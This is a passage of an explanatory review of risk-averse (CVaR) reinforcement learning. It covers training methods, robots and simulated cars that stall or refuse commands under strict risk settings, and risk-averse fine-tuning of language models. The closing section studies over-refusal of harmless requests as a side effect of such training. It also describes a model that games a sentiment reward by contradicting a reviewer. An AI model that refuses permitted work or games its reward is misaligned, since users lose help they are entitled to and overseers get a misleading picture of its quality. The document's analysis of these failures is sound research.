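where πₙ is a risk-neutral policy, π′ is an adjustable one and w(s) is a weight between 0 and 1. The CVaR gradient trains π′ and w on the worst attempts. Meanwhile, πₙ learns from a store of all past attempts, using a method designed for fixed datasets. Because πₙ already knows how to get good returns, the mixture is less likely to produce a batch full of identical failures.

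In Luo and colleagues' maze, the weight on the adjustable policy was high only around the starting point, where the safe and risky routes separate. After that, the agent could follow the risk-neutral policy to the goal. The comparison with the standard method favored the mixture, because the researchers gave it the best risk-neutral policy in advance.

In the other tasks, the mixture agent's risk-neutral part had to learn during training. One task was a simulated moon landing, where touching down on the right half of the ground adds a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. At α = 0.1, the mixture agent's average return was similar to the risk-neutral agent's, but it landed on the left more often. In the Driving Game at α = 0.05, the mixture agent had a better average return and CVaR than the standard method. CeSoR, which controls the training conditions, did slightly better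 still.

The mixture works less well when the risk-neutral policy chooses poor actions. When Luo and colleagues trained a risk-neutral network for 3,000 moon landings and then froze it, the resulting mixture was a worse risk-averse policy. They suggest that the network had been trained mostly on states along its usual path and chose poor actions elsewhere.

Mead and colleagues increased the conflict by adding 70 points for landing on the right. The right side is then 70 points better on average but about 70 points worse in CVaR at α = 0.2. The mixture converged to the risk-neutral policy, so it overcorrected and the agent took too much risk. Luo and Delage found that the mixture only slightly outperformed the standard method in the original landing task, and its performance in their pendulum task was sensitive to its settings.

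### Weighting rewards by predicted risk

After an attempt ends, the standard method either learns from all of it or discards it. Suppose two attempts are identical for 30 steps, after which one has bad luck and the other doesn't. The first 30 steps are equally informative in both, but the method may learn from one attempt and discard the other.

Kim and Min instead weight each reward by the current probability that the attempt will end among the worst fraction α of attempts. This doesn't change the objective when returns vary continuously, because the average of "reward if the attempt ends badly, otherwise 0" equals the average of the reward times the current probability of a bad ending. A separate model learns to predict that probability from the agent's situation and its total reward so far, and an ordinary policy gradient uses the weighted rewards.

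In the blackjack game, this made the gradient much less noisy:

| Stopping point | Variance with the standard method | Variance with predictive weights |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral optimum | 96.9 | 33.7 |
| CVaR optimum | 24.7 | 6.7 |

Kim and Min used 16 games per update. The standard method would need about 46 games at the first stopping point and 59 at the second to match the lower variance. They proved that weighting reduces the variance of each reward term, but not that it always reduces the variance of the whole gradient.

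Tied returns are a problem for this method too. Kim and Min show that ties at the cut-off can shift the weighted objective by as much as the cut-off's absolute value times the share of attempts tied there. At one point in the original Guarded Maze, about 90% of attempts scored −32, so the error could reach 28.8. The method estimates α times CVaR, which has an absolute value of only 1.6 there. The guarantee is therefore of little use when an agent is stuck behind a tail barrier.

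Luo and Delage tested the method with neural networks and 20 attempts per update. In their maze, the agent began to earn reward but eventually failed, and in the moon-landing task it never learned a reasonable policy. They suspect that the prediction model is hard to learn because it takes the running total of rewards as an input. In the pendulum task, better use of data helped the agent earn high returns, but it was not reliably risk-averse because it did not consistently avoid the region with noisy rewards.

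### Capping successes instead of discarding them

Return Capping keeps every attempt but counts any return R above a cap C as C, so the agent maximises the average of min(R, C). In the betting game, the right cap is a profit of 16 tokens, so a profit of 100 counts as 16. The agent still learns from successful attempts, but exceptionally large wins don't encourage it to take more risk.

Mead and colleagues proved that this leads to the same best policies as CVaR if C is the α-quantile of the best CVaR policy. The average capped return has two parts:

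- The worst fraction α of attempts contributes at most α times the best achievable CVaR.
- The other attempts contribute at most (1 − α)C, because none can count for more than C.

The policy with the best CVaR reaches both limits. Any other policy that maximises the capped average must reach them too, so it also has the best CVaR.

Nobody knows the right cap before training, so Mead and colleagues use an estimate and move it part of the way towards the current α-quantile after each batch. On its own, this update could make the gradient disappear again. If the quantile equals the tied worst return, the cap drops towards that value and every attempt counts the same.

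One remedy is to set a minimum for the cap, often just above the score for doing nothing. Attempts that do better than inaction then keep their advantage even when most of the batch has failed. This gives the algorithm information that the standard method lacks, namely that inaction isn't good enough. But if the minimum is too high, the agent gets credit for gains that CVaR would ignore and may take too much risk.

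Mead and colleagues compared the method with both versions of CVaR training:

| Task | Standard CVaR gradient | CVaR with PPO | Return Capping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting, α = 0.2 | Bet nothing | Lower CVaR than Return Capping | Best CVaR |
| Road navigation, α = 0.05 | Learned much more slowly | Similar in six runs, failed in two | Learned reliably |
| Guarded Maze, α = 0.05 | Reached the target in none of six runs | Safe route in two of six runs | Safe route in all six runs |
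| Moon landing, α = 0.2 | No successful policy | Landed on the left but very cautiously | Landed on the left without excess caution |

In a grid version of the maze at α = 0.2, CVaR with PPO found the safe route every time, but Return Capping needed only about half as many steps. That reduction is smaller than the fivefold one that might be expected from keeping all the attempts instead of a fifth of them.

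The moon landing is especially informative because landing on the right earns an extra 70 points. An agent has to give up average return to land on the left, so a method can't succeed just by getting better at the risk-neutral task. The agents trained using CVaR with PPO and Return Capping both chose the left. The CVaR with PPO agent was overcautious in how it landed.

Choosing the minimum cap takes care. In both mazes, a low minimum worked best, and even the theoretically correct value led agents to the short, risky route. Mead and colleagues suggest that a low cap makes the agent indifferent to the length of its route at first, which gives it time to discover the safe one. In the moon landing, a minimum based on doing nothing did not work consistently, so they had to use the CVaR of a risk-neutral policy, and training that policy took another 400,000 steps.

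Luo and Delage also found too much risk-taking in their tests. When they gave Return Capping the correct cap in their maze, it earned high returns but did not always choose the safe route. In the pendulum task, it did not consistently avoid the noisy region.

### Adding a quantile term

CVaR is the average of all the quantiles below α. Luo and Delage use this to estimate the same objective in two ways, with ω as the weight on the second:

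(1 − ω) CVaR_α(R) + ω × (average of q_β(R) for β between 0 and α)

The two parts are equal, so the choice of ω doesn't change which policy is best, but the parts produce different learning signals. The first part uses the standard CVaR gradient. The second uses a network that predicts the quantiles of future returns. At level β, a result above the predicted quantile counts as +β and a result below it as −(1 − β).

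At β = 0.05, for example, the signals are +0.05 and −0.95. A bad result has 19 times the effect of a good one, but good results are 19 times as common when the prediction is accurate, so the agent still learns from successes. The algorithm draws a new β at the start of each attempt and adjusts it as rewards arrive, to match how static quantiles change during a task.

In the maze at α = 0.1, the standard method again learned nothing useful, while the new method quickly learned to take the safe route. In the moon landing task at α = 0.2, the new method had the highest CVaR of all the methods tested and a slightly better average than Return Capping, and it landed on the left close to 100% of the time. In the pendulum task, where the standard method was already cautious but slow to learn, the new method was strongly risk-averse and still earned high returns.

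The landing and pendulum tasks are easier tests of risk aversion than they may seem. Their random rewards have a mean of 0, so an agent can avoid them without lowering its average reward. Mead and colleagues point out that landing on the left can be the best policy for both the average and the tail. Gains on both measures are still good evidence that the standard agent had failed to learn, but the tasks don't show how the new method handles a conflict between the two.

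The method also needs a schedule for ω. Luo and Delage kept it at 0.5 throughout the maze task. In the moon-landing task, they held it at 0.5 for the first 40% of training and then reduced it gradually to 0. In the pendulum task, they dropped it to 0 after the first quarter. Once ω reaches 0, the method becomes the standard CVaR gradient and has the same convergence properties. They have not proved that the quantile part converges from an arbitrary starting policy.

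### Tests beyond small simulated tasks

Most of this evidence comes from mazes, games and simple simulated machines. Luo and Delage's networks had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 units. The most complex body was Luo and colleagues' four-legged Ant, with 113 inputs and eight controls. Its results are hard to interpret because of the wandering problem that Luo and Delage identified.

Kim and Min also tested an agent that traded two stocks against each other, using real prices from 990 days between 2015 and 2018. The agent adjusted its position every ten minutes. They trained it on the first 330 days, then periodically retrained it on the previous ten days. With α = 0.2, only two of those ten days are in the tail, so a method that also learns from the other eight has an advantage.

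Predictive weights produced a higher cumulative return than the other methods. But the agent's objective was the average daily return plus only 0.1 times its CVaR, and Kim and Min did not report CVaR on the test days. The result shows that the method can earn more from limited real data, but not whether the agent became better at avoiding bad days.

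## Evidence from robots and driving

A robot can fail by crashing or by not finishing its task, and experiments can count the two separately. In most experiments, moderate risk aversion led to fewer crashes and more completed tasks, because a crash usually ends the attempt. With strong risk aversion, some of the same robots slowed down, ran out of time or did not move.

Most of these robots use distributional reinforcement learning, which also learns from successful attempts, unlike the training that left agents stuck in the Guarded Maze or hanging back in Greenberg and colleagues' Driving Game. When a robot trained this way stands still, the cause is not that training discarded its successes.

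### Grasping with real arms

Bodnar, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping*, trained robot arms to pick objects out of a bin using only a camera image. The arms learned from 559,642 attempts that other policies had made over five months. In the test, seven arms worked through bins of six objects, for a total of 210 grasps per policy. The policies in this table learned from the same data and differed only in their risk measure:

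| Risk measure | Successful grasps |
|---|---|
| Wang, risk-averse | 87.6% |
| CVaR, α = 0.4 | 85.2% |
| Power law, risk-averse | 83.8% |
| Risk-neutral | 82.0% |
| Wang, risk-seeking | 78.1% |

The Wang measure comes from insurance pricing. Its risk-averse version gives bad outcomes more weight and good ones less, but unlike CVaR, it gives every outcome some weight.

All three risk-averse policies did slightly better than the risk-neutral one. The best made 12 more successful grasps out of 210, a difference of about 1.6 standard errors if the grasps were independent. Bodnar and colleagues emphasise a larger gain of 17.6 percentage points over QT-Opt, an earlier method that predicts only the average return, but 12 of those points came from predicting the whole distribution of returns, not from risk aversion.

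The risk-averse policies also did less damage. The three of them broke one gripper finger in 630 grasps, while the two risk-neutral policies that predicted distributions broke four in 420 and the risk-seeking policy broke four in 210. Bodnar and colleagues note that these numbers are too small to be statistically significant.

Some of the caution was useful. The arm with CVaR at α = 0.4 would release a poorly held object and try again, mostly to move objects from the corners of the bin to the middle. But with paper cup sleeves, which are hard to grasp, the risk-averse arms often kept searching for an ideal position and never attempted a grasp. There is no count of how often this happened. Since an attempt without a grasp counts as a failure, the higher success rates already account for these cases.

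A stricter setting, α = 0.25, caused more problems in simulation. The arm was prone to ending the attempt immediately, and its success rate fluctuated during training. A successful grasp earned 1 point, each time step lost 0.01, and stopping immediately lost nothing. By the threshold formula for a single gamble, an agent at α = 0.25 should stop whenever its chance of missing is above roughly 25%. An arm that has only begun to learn misses far more often than that, so stopping is its best option until it improves.

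The arm eventually improved, reaching 93.3% success, about the same as the risk-neutral policy's 92.8%. A fifth of its actions during training were random, which may have kept it trying to grasp. Training with the two risk-averse measures that also count good outcomes led to slightly higher success rates, 94.2% and 95.0%.

### A walking robot that refuses to climb

Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, recorded refusals directly. They commanded ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to walk up a step at 1.2 metres per second. An operator could make the robot more or less cautious by changing one number, the parameter of a Wang measure. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

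| Setting | 27 cm step: refused | Failed | Climbed | 41 cm step: refused | Failed | Climbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Risk-neutral | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Risk-seeking | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

On the higher step, the risk-averse robot mostly stood in front of the obstacle and ignored the command. No setting got the robot up that step, so staying put avoided six failed attempts and lost no successful climbs. On the lower step, the least cautious setting did best, and the risk-averse robot may have missed climbs it could have made. But with eight tries per setting, the difference between five successes and two could easily be chance.

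Results were similar on their simulated obstacle course. The risk-averse robot walked slowly and descended steep stairs safely every time, while the risk-seeking robot usually fell. But the risk-averse robot would not cross a 55 cm barrier, which the risk-seeking robot got over in most attempts. An operator who needed to get the robot across would consider the risk-averse one too cautious at the barrier but about right on the stairs.

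Schneider and colleagues also tried to get the same range of behaviour from risk-neutral training by changing the reward. In one version, the most cautious setting reduced the reward for following speed commands to zero. The robot, which had no risk measure, learned to stop walking because nothing in its reward gave it a reason to move.

### Small drones and wheeled robots

In *Adaptive Risk-Tendency* (2022), Liu, van Kampen and de Croon flew a 27.5-gram drone through three cluttered spaces it had not encountered in training. It detected obstacles with four lasers, one in each direction. With CVaR at α = 0.1, the drone reached its goal in all 15 flights. The risk-neutral drone reached it in 10 and collided in the other five, including all three flights in the most difficult space.

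The cautious drone never stalled in either space, but its successful flights took 42% longer than the risk-neutral drone's in the first and 33% longer in the second. In a separate test with a U-shaped obstacle, every version got stuck in the corner, including the risk-neutral one, probably because such obstacles were rare in training. Stalling is therefore not necessarily a sign of risk aversion.

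He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, used CVaR as a limit instead of a goal. Their method, VIA, maximises average return while limiting how much time the robot spends dangerously close to obstacles in its worst runs. After training in simulation, it also worked on a physical robot, the four-wheeled Clearpath Jackal.

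### When caution raises the success rate

Every run ends in success, a collision or neither. Risk aversion therefore raises the success rate as long as it prevents more collisions than it adds unfinished runs. The drone's simulated flights show where this stops being true. Liu, van Kampen and de Croon tested one trained network at five values of α, with 100 flights at each, so the algorithm and the training stayed fixed. These are the results with 12 obstacles:

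| α | Reached goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (risk-neutral) | 57% | 41% | 2% | 8.1 s |
| 0.75 | 62% | 31% | 7% | 8.6 s |
| 0.5 | 66% | 28% | 6% | 9.5 s |
| 0.25 | 67% | 25% | 8% | 13.2 s |
| 0.1 | 59% | 17% | 24% | 18.5 s |

Lowering α from 1 to 0.5 cut collisions by 13 percentage points and raised unfinished flights by only 4 points. Lowering it further to 0.1 cut collisions by another 11 points but raised unfinished flights by another 18 points, so fewer drones reached the goal. Differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the overall rise in unfinished flights, from 2% to 24%, is too large for that.

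The drone ran out of time at α = 0.1 even though its reward penalised delay. Hovering for the full 20 seconds lost 20 points, not much less than the 25 points for a collision. The agent also discounted later penalties, so the delay counted for less at takeoff. Some drones may have been flying slowly towards the goal rather than hovering, since the average time was already close to the limit.

Strict caution did less harm when there were fewer obstacles. With six obstacles, 74% of flights succeeded at α = 0.1 and 67% at α = 1. Changing α made almost no difference when there were two obstacles.

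Surprisingly, the cautious drones also earned more reward on average. With six obstacles, the average return was 33.5 at α = 0.1 and 23.4 at α = 1, the risk-neutral setting. A risk-neutral agent is supposed to maximise this average, so a risk-averse agent could beat it only if the risk-neutral agent's predictions were inaccurate. Liu, van Kampen and de Croon also trained a separate risk-neutral network, which did little better, at 25.6.

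One explanation is that the drone, with only four lasers, underestimated how often it would hit something. CVaR treats failures as more likely than predicted, which would partly correct this mistake. Schneider and colleagues found that their simulated walking robot's average return also generally rose with risk aversion. If these gains come from correcting poor predictions, a robot with better sensors or training would gain less from risk aversion.

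Limits on tail costs can raise success too. He and colleagues compared VIA with six other methods across ten simulated navigation scenarios. The last column is what remains after successes and collisions, and the table omits one of the two methods that had no safety limit:

| Method | What it limits | Success | Collision | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Nothing | 76.7% | 15.0% | 8.3% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Average cost | 64.0% | 36.0% | 0% |
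| RCPO | Average cost | 90.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| WCSAC | CVaR of cost | 88.0% | 12.0% | 0% |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR of cost | 76.0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| VIA | CVaR of cost | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0% |

None of the three methods that limit CVaR left a run unfinished. The two weaker ones failed by colliding, so they were not cautious enough. Results also varied widely among methods with the same kind of limit, which suggests that the learning algorithm matters at least as much as whether the limit applies to average or tail costs.

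WCSAC (Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, estimates the mean and variance of future safety costs and calculates CVaR from them, assuming the costs follow a bell curve. According to *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), the almost risk-neutral level of α = 0.9 gave WCSAC its best results for both reward and cost in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks.

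A strict risk limit also doesn't guarantee a cautious robot. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that WCSAC can fail to find a policy that meets its risk limit in complex environments, perhaps because of how it approximates risk.

In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025), limiting tail costs made simulated agents more cautious in tasks that reward speed. In an object-pushing task, however, the agent with the limit earned more reward than one with no limit.

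Fewer crashes may also help a robot learn. *RACER* (2024) describes using a CVaR objective to train a car to drive as fast as possible over an uneven outdoor course. The objective was meant to limit damage to the car and make it faster in the end by avoiding rollovers and high-speed collisions during training.

### Stalling in unfamiliar traffic

The clearest case of inaction comes from simulated driving. Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, trained a single network to drive at any risk level by including that level, α, in its inputs. The car had to turn left across oncoming traffic or merge onto a highway. It lost 50 points if it collided, earned more points the sooner it completed the manoeuvre, and scored 0 if it did neither.

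In traffic like its training traffic, the car completed every turn and merge at α = 0.3 or below. Tang and colleagues then made the traffic faster, denser or both, in six combinations with 100 trials each. The ranges below cover all six combinations. DDPG is a standard risk-neutral algorithm with a similar network.

| Driver | Left turns completed | Left-turn collisions | Merges completed | Merge collisions |
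|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.02 | 100% | 0% | 1–7% | 0–1% |
| α = 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 5–11% | 0–1% |
| α = 0.3 | 100% | 0% | 43–57% | 0–1% |
| α = 0.6 | 97–100% | 0–3% | 70–94% | 0–2% |
| α = 1 | 74–85% | 15–26% | 76–92% | 8–18% |
| DDPG | 80–94% | 6–20% | 95–99% | 1–5% |

Tang and colleagues' strictest driver was the best at left turns, but it almost never completed a merge in the new traffic. In at least 92% of its merge attempts, it neither merged nor collided. The researchers write that their cautious drivers avoided crashes while keeping a high success rate, which is true of the left turns but not of these merges.

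The network merged every time in familiar traffic and usually merged in the new traffic at α = 0.6, so it had learned how to merge. This failure therefore differs from the one in the Guarded Maze, where the agent never learned the safe route.

Stalling may have been the best choice under the agent's objective. For a merge worth about 15 points, a CVaR agent at α = 0.02 should refuse to merge if the chance of a collision is above 0.5%. DDPG collided in 1–5% of merges, and 100 trials are too few to show whether any driver could have stayed below 0.5%.

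However, the paper's formula for CVaR implies a much milder setting. For a normal distribution, CVaR at level α is the mean minus φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α standard deviations, where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative probability. Tang and colleagues' formula instead subtracts φ(α)/Φ(α) standard deviations, which gives the CVaR at level Φ(α). That level is 0.51 when the nominal α is 0.02 and 0.84 when it is 1.

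If the code used the printed formula, the strictest driver should have accepted a collision risk of up to about 5%, and much of its stalling was more cautious than its objective required. The α = 1 driver also wasn't risk-neutral, so DDPG is the better baseline.

A second simulator, CARLA, produced a milder version of the same pattern. At α = 0.2, the car completed all of its left turns and 83% of its merges, and it collided in 2% of merges. At α = 0.5, it completed 89% of its merges but only 76% of its left turns, colliding in the other 24%.

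Tang and colleagues had first tried to make the car safer without a risk measure, by raising the collision penalty to as much as 1,000 points. The resulting cars became overly conservative and often did not attempt the manoeuvre, as the single-gamble formulas predict.

### The freezing robot problem

Robots also stop for reasons unrelated to tail objectives. In 2010, Trautman and Krause described the "freezing robot problem". A robot crossing a crowd predicts where each person will walk, and its predictions become less certain the further ahead it looks. Soon the places where people might be cover all the available space, so every path looks unsafe and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

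Trautman and Krause argued that even with more accurate predictions of each person's movements, a robot would still freeze in a dense enough crowd, because its model leaves out cooperation. People adjust their paths to make room for one another, and they do the same for a robot. Trautman and Krause proposed predicting the movements of the robot and the people jointly, so that the planner can find paths that open up as people step aside.

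Suppose a robot must pass ten people and predicts that each has an independent 10% chance of blocking its way. The chance of at least one collision is 65%. If each person on a collision course would step aside 95% of the time, the chance is only 4.9%. A risk-neutral robot that gains 1 point for crossing and loses 9 for a collision accepts a collision risk of up to 10%, so it crosses only if its model accounts for people stepping aside. A robot using CVaR at α = 0.1 accepts a risk of only up to 1%, so it stays put with either model.

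A bad model of other people can therefore freeze a risk-neutral robot, and a strict risk level can keep a robot frozen even after the model improves. Tang and colleagues' merging car is closer to the second case. It faced some drivers who yielded and others who sped up, but it used the same network at every risk level, and raising α was enough to get it moving.

Robots are more likely to freeze when they plan for the single worst case. *RCSP* (2026) describes a navigation planner that simulates several possible futures for each command and scores the command by its average result over the worst fraction α of them. If the planner used only the worst future, one unlikely or noisy simulation could make the robot brake, hesitate or fail to finish, even when most of the plausible futures are safe.

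Running too few simulations can make a robot more cautious even if the designer doesn't change the risk level. With 20 simulations and α = 0.05, the worst 5% is a single simulation, so the planner uses only the worst case. With 200 simulations, it averages the worst ten.

### Changing the risk level during operation

The best level of risk aversion depends on the situation. The most risk-averse driving agent was the best at left turns but performed very poorly when merging in unfamiliar traffic. The walking robot did best with a bold setting on a step it could climb, while a cautious setting kept it from repeatedly trying and failing to climb a step it couldn't. For the simulated drone, α = 0.1 gave the highest average return with six obstacles, and α = 0.25 gave the highest with 12.

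One response is to train a single network for many risk levels, with the level as an input that an operator sets. Choi, Dance and colleagues did this in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021) for a mobile robot that navigates offices. If the robot turns out to be too timid, the operator can change its risk level without retraining it. If raising α gets the robot moving again, as it did for the drone and the merging car, this also shows that the robot has the necessary skills and that its timidity comes from how it weighs the outcomes it predicts. Researchers have since applied the same idea to language models.

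Another response is to let the robot adjust the level itself. Liu, van Kampen and de Croon's adaptive drone repeats these steps ten times a second:

1. Predict the distribution of returns for the action it is taking.
2. Measure how widely the lower half of that distribution spreads below the median.
3. Lower α if this spread has grown since the last step and raise it if the spread has shrunk, keeping α between 0.1 and 1.

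In one simulated flight, the drone started at full speed with α = 1, became cautious among the obstacles in the middle, and sped up again near the goal. In the 15 real flights, it had no collisions and was faster than the drone with a fixed α of 0.1 in all three spaces. In the second space, its flights took only 7% longer than the risk-neutral drone's successful ones.

In simulated flights with 12 obstacles, the adaptive drone reached the goal 70% of the time, collided 15% of the time and ran out of time in the other 15%. A drone with α fixed at 0.25 reached the goal 67% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The adaptive drone had a clearer advantage over one with α fixed at 0.1, which collided about as rarely but took 18.5 seconds per flight on average, compared with 11.8 for the adaptive drone.

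The drone adjusts α according to how uncertain the next part of the flight looks. To keep a CVaR plan consistent, it would have to adjust α according to how lucky it has been so far. It is therefore not maximising the CVaR of the whole flight at any one level, so its success, collisions and speed are better measures of its performance than a CVaR score.

Other robots use different signals to adjust their caution. *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (2023) describes a four-legged robot that switches policies according to the spread of its predicted returns. In *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Schubert, Eimer and colleagues also found that a fixed risk level was suboptimal and proposed selecting a new one at each step. A simpler rule makes a robot more cautious as it gets closer to an obstacle.

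All such rules depend on the robot noticing the danger. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, point out that a hidden current or gust of wind may not show up in the signal that sets α. They also identify a mismatch with training. An adaptive rule changes the risk level partway through an attempt, but a robot in training usually keeps one level throughout, so it gets little practice at changing levels.

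Early in training, their alternative varies the robot's weighting of good and bad outcomes from one decision to the next. In operation, the robot considers a range of weightings and chooses the action that scores best under the least favourable one. Although this rule is cautious, Zhang, Chang and colleagues report fewer collisions and more completed tasks across several simulated environments and vehicle types.

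## Language models trained on their worst responses

A language model can avoid a bad rating on almost any request by refusing to answer, much as a robot can avoid a crash by standing still. Several recent methods train language models to improve their worst responses, so excessive refusal would be a natural side effect. But the studies of these methods mostly measure harm, and none reports refusals of harmless requests among its main results.

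### Two kinds of worst response

A response's score depends on the prompt and on the words the model happens to choose. "The worst 10% of responses" can therefore mean the lowest-scoring responses in a batch that covers many prompts, which mostly come from hard prompts. It can also mean the lowest-scoring of many responses to the same prompt, which are the model's unlucky attempts.

Suppose that a tenth of prompts are hostile, and every response to them scores below −3. The rest are ordinary questions. An answer to one of these scores 2 in 90% of attempts and −3 in the other 10%, while a refusal always scores 0. At α = 0.1, the two tails lead to different behaviour:

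- **Across prompts:** the worst tenth consists entirely of responses to hostile prompts. Whether the model answers or refuses the ordinary questions doesn't affect the score.
- **Within each prompt:** the worst tenth of answers to an ordinary question average −3, so refusing scores better.

Training on the second kind of tail favors refusal in this example whenever α is below 0.25, even though answering scores 1.5 on average. Training on the first kind could still increase refusals indirectly, because a model that learns to refuse hostile prompts may also refuse ordinary questions that look similar.

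### Why a perfect learner would ignore α

Liu and colleagues, who train one model to work at many risk levels, use the second kind of tail. For a prompt x and a response y, they define the return as

G(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where r is the reward model's rating, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the penalty for drifting away from it. Training maximises the CVaR of G for each prompt, averaged over prompts.

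Surprisingly, this objective gives no extra reason to refuse if the model can learn any policy at all. The best risk-neutral policy for this kind of return has a well-known form:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this policy into the formula for G gives β ln Z(x), whatever the response. Every response then has the same return, so the worst tenth are as good as the average. CVaR can never exceed the average, and no policy has a better average than π*. The best risk-neutral policy is therefore also the best policy at every α.

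This happens because the rating depends only on the text, which the model controls. A model that could distinguish its good answers from its bad ones would stop giving the bad ones. Refusal becomes a better option when the model can't distinguish them, for example when it has to guess a date. Real models have such limits, so α can matter in practice, but its effect should shrink as models get better at distinguishing their good answers from their bad ones.

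### Film reviews and toxic comments

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) took the first step in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* by adding CVaR to RLHF. Their method generates one response to each prompt in a batch and trains on the tail of lowest-scoring responses across prompts.

They took two precautions to make sure the model also learned from good responses. They started with a model they had already tuned on positive or non-toxic text. They then trained on whole batches at first and gradually reduced the share of each batch they kept, a schedule they adapted from CeSoR. In their tests of different settings, the share reached its target only after 95% of training. The targets were also fairly mild, with α between 0.2 and 0.4.

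The models were GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. In one task, the model had to complete a film review as positively as possible. In the other two, it had to continue online text without being toxic. Separate classifiers scored the results. The table gives average scores on the hardest prompts, where higher is better:

| Task | Model | Standard RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
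|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Film reviews | GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Jigsaw comments | GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The GPT-2 scores are averages over three training runs. The gain on film reviews is only about two standard errors, but the gains on the toxicity tasks are much clearer. GPT-J had a single run, which covered only 70% of the training data because of a time limit.

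Risk aversion slightly reduced fluency. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text, in this case a fixed set of positive film reviews, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 for GPT-2 and from 22.1 to 23.0 for GPT-J. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised GPT-2's average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 but also raised its perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

Throughout training, the model produced about as many tokens as the standard model, or more, so it did not become terse. It also didn't resort to repeating a positive word to offset a negative prompt.

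Chaudhary and colleagues report better scores for the risk-averse model across all prompts, as well as on the hard ones. This is unexpected, since standard RLHF aims for the best average. The risk-averse model may have scored higher because it drifted further from its starting point. Standard RLHF penalises this drift, but the classifier scores don't include the penalty. The rise in perplexity fits this explanation.

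These results are weak evidence about refusal because the tasks give the model no real way to refuse. It has to continue a text, and the closest it can come to declining is to write something bland. One published example shows a different problem. The prompt is a review that calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continues with "was fantastic and I loved", which gets a better sentiment score by contradicting the reviewer.

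### One model with an adjustable risk level

Liu and colleagues make the risk level, α, an input, as the designers of some robots do. Their method adds five sets of small adjustments to the model's attention layers, and a small network sets their mix for each α. This increases the parameter count of their smallest model by about 1%. Describing the risk level in the prompt worked less well, even when they trained the model to follow the description.

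Training draws α from five levels between 0.1 and 0.9 and generates 32 responses to each prompt. Another network predicts the cut-off for the tail. As in Return Capping, any score above the cut-off is lowered to the cut-off.

To isolate the effect of this training method, Liu and colleagues also trained a separate model at each risk level. In most cases, these models did better than those trained at the same level with Chaudhary and colleagues' method, which suggests that discarding good responses hurts language models too. But the two methods also differed in which tail they used for training. Liu and colleagues describe the earlier method as maximising CVaR within each prompt, although its algorithm ranks responses across the batch.

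They tested film reviews, toxic text and a safety task with 19 categories of harm. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses and averaged the scores of the worst fraction. If strict training makes a model too cautious, the drop in its scores should be easiest to see when the average includes most of its responses. The table therefore compares models trained at a strict and a mild level, using Chaudhary and colleagues' method on Pythia-70M, a small open model. Higher scores are better.

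| Task | Training α | Worst 20% of responses | Worst 80% of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Film reviews | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Toxic text | 0.1 | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| Toxic text | 0.9 | −0.292 | −0.094 |
| Safety | 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Safety | 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |

On film reviews, the strict model did much better in its worst responses and slightly worse when most responses count. This is the expected trade-off, but scores varied by about 0.25 between runs, so the difference of 0.10 could easily be chance. On the other two tasks, the strict model scored at least as well on both measures.

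The safety scores can't rule out overcaution. They measure only harmlessness, so a model that refused every request could score very well. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest model in the study, was tested only for harmlessness. Its scores follow the same pattern, with 9.25 for strict training and 8.86 for mild training on the worst 80% of responses. The experiment had no helpfulness score and no harmless requests, so it couldn't have detected a loss of helpfulness at small α.

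The larger models' safety scores also differ from Pythia-70M's by oddly uniform amounts. Liu and colleagues report scores for an untrained model, a prompted one and models trained at five fixed levels. All 28 of these scores are exactly 0.05 higher for Pythia-2.8B than for Pythia-70M. For Llama, the 20 scores at fixed training levels are all 0.11 or 0.12 higher than for Pythia-70M. Scores typically varied by about 0.2 between runs, so independent experiments would be very unlikely to produce such uniform gaps. Until someone explains these gaps, the larger models add little independent evidence.

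In the paper's sample answers, the adjustable model was asked how to poison a boss and declined at all four risk settings shown. At α = 0.2, it firmly advised against poisoning the boss and suggested legal advice or looking for another job. At α = 0.8, it also called the idea illegal, but then said that any attempt should be supervised by a licensed professional. The strictest answer was more than twice as long as the one at α = 0.6. Risk aversion improved a justified refusal here, but the samples include no harmless requests.

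### Limits on the whole distribution of harm

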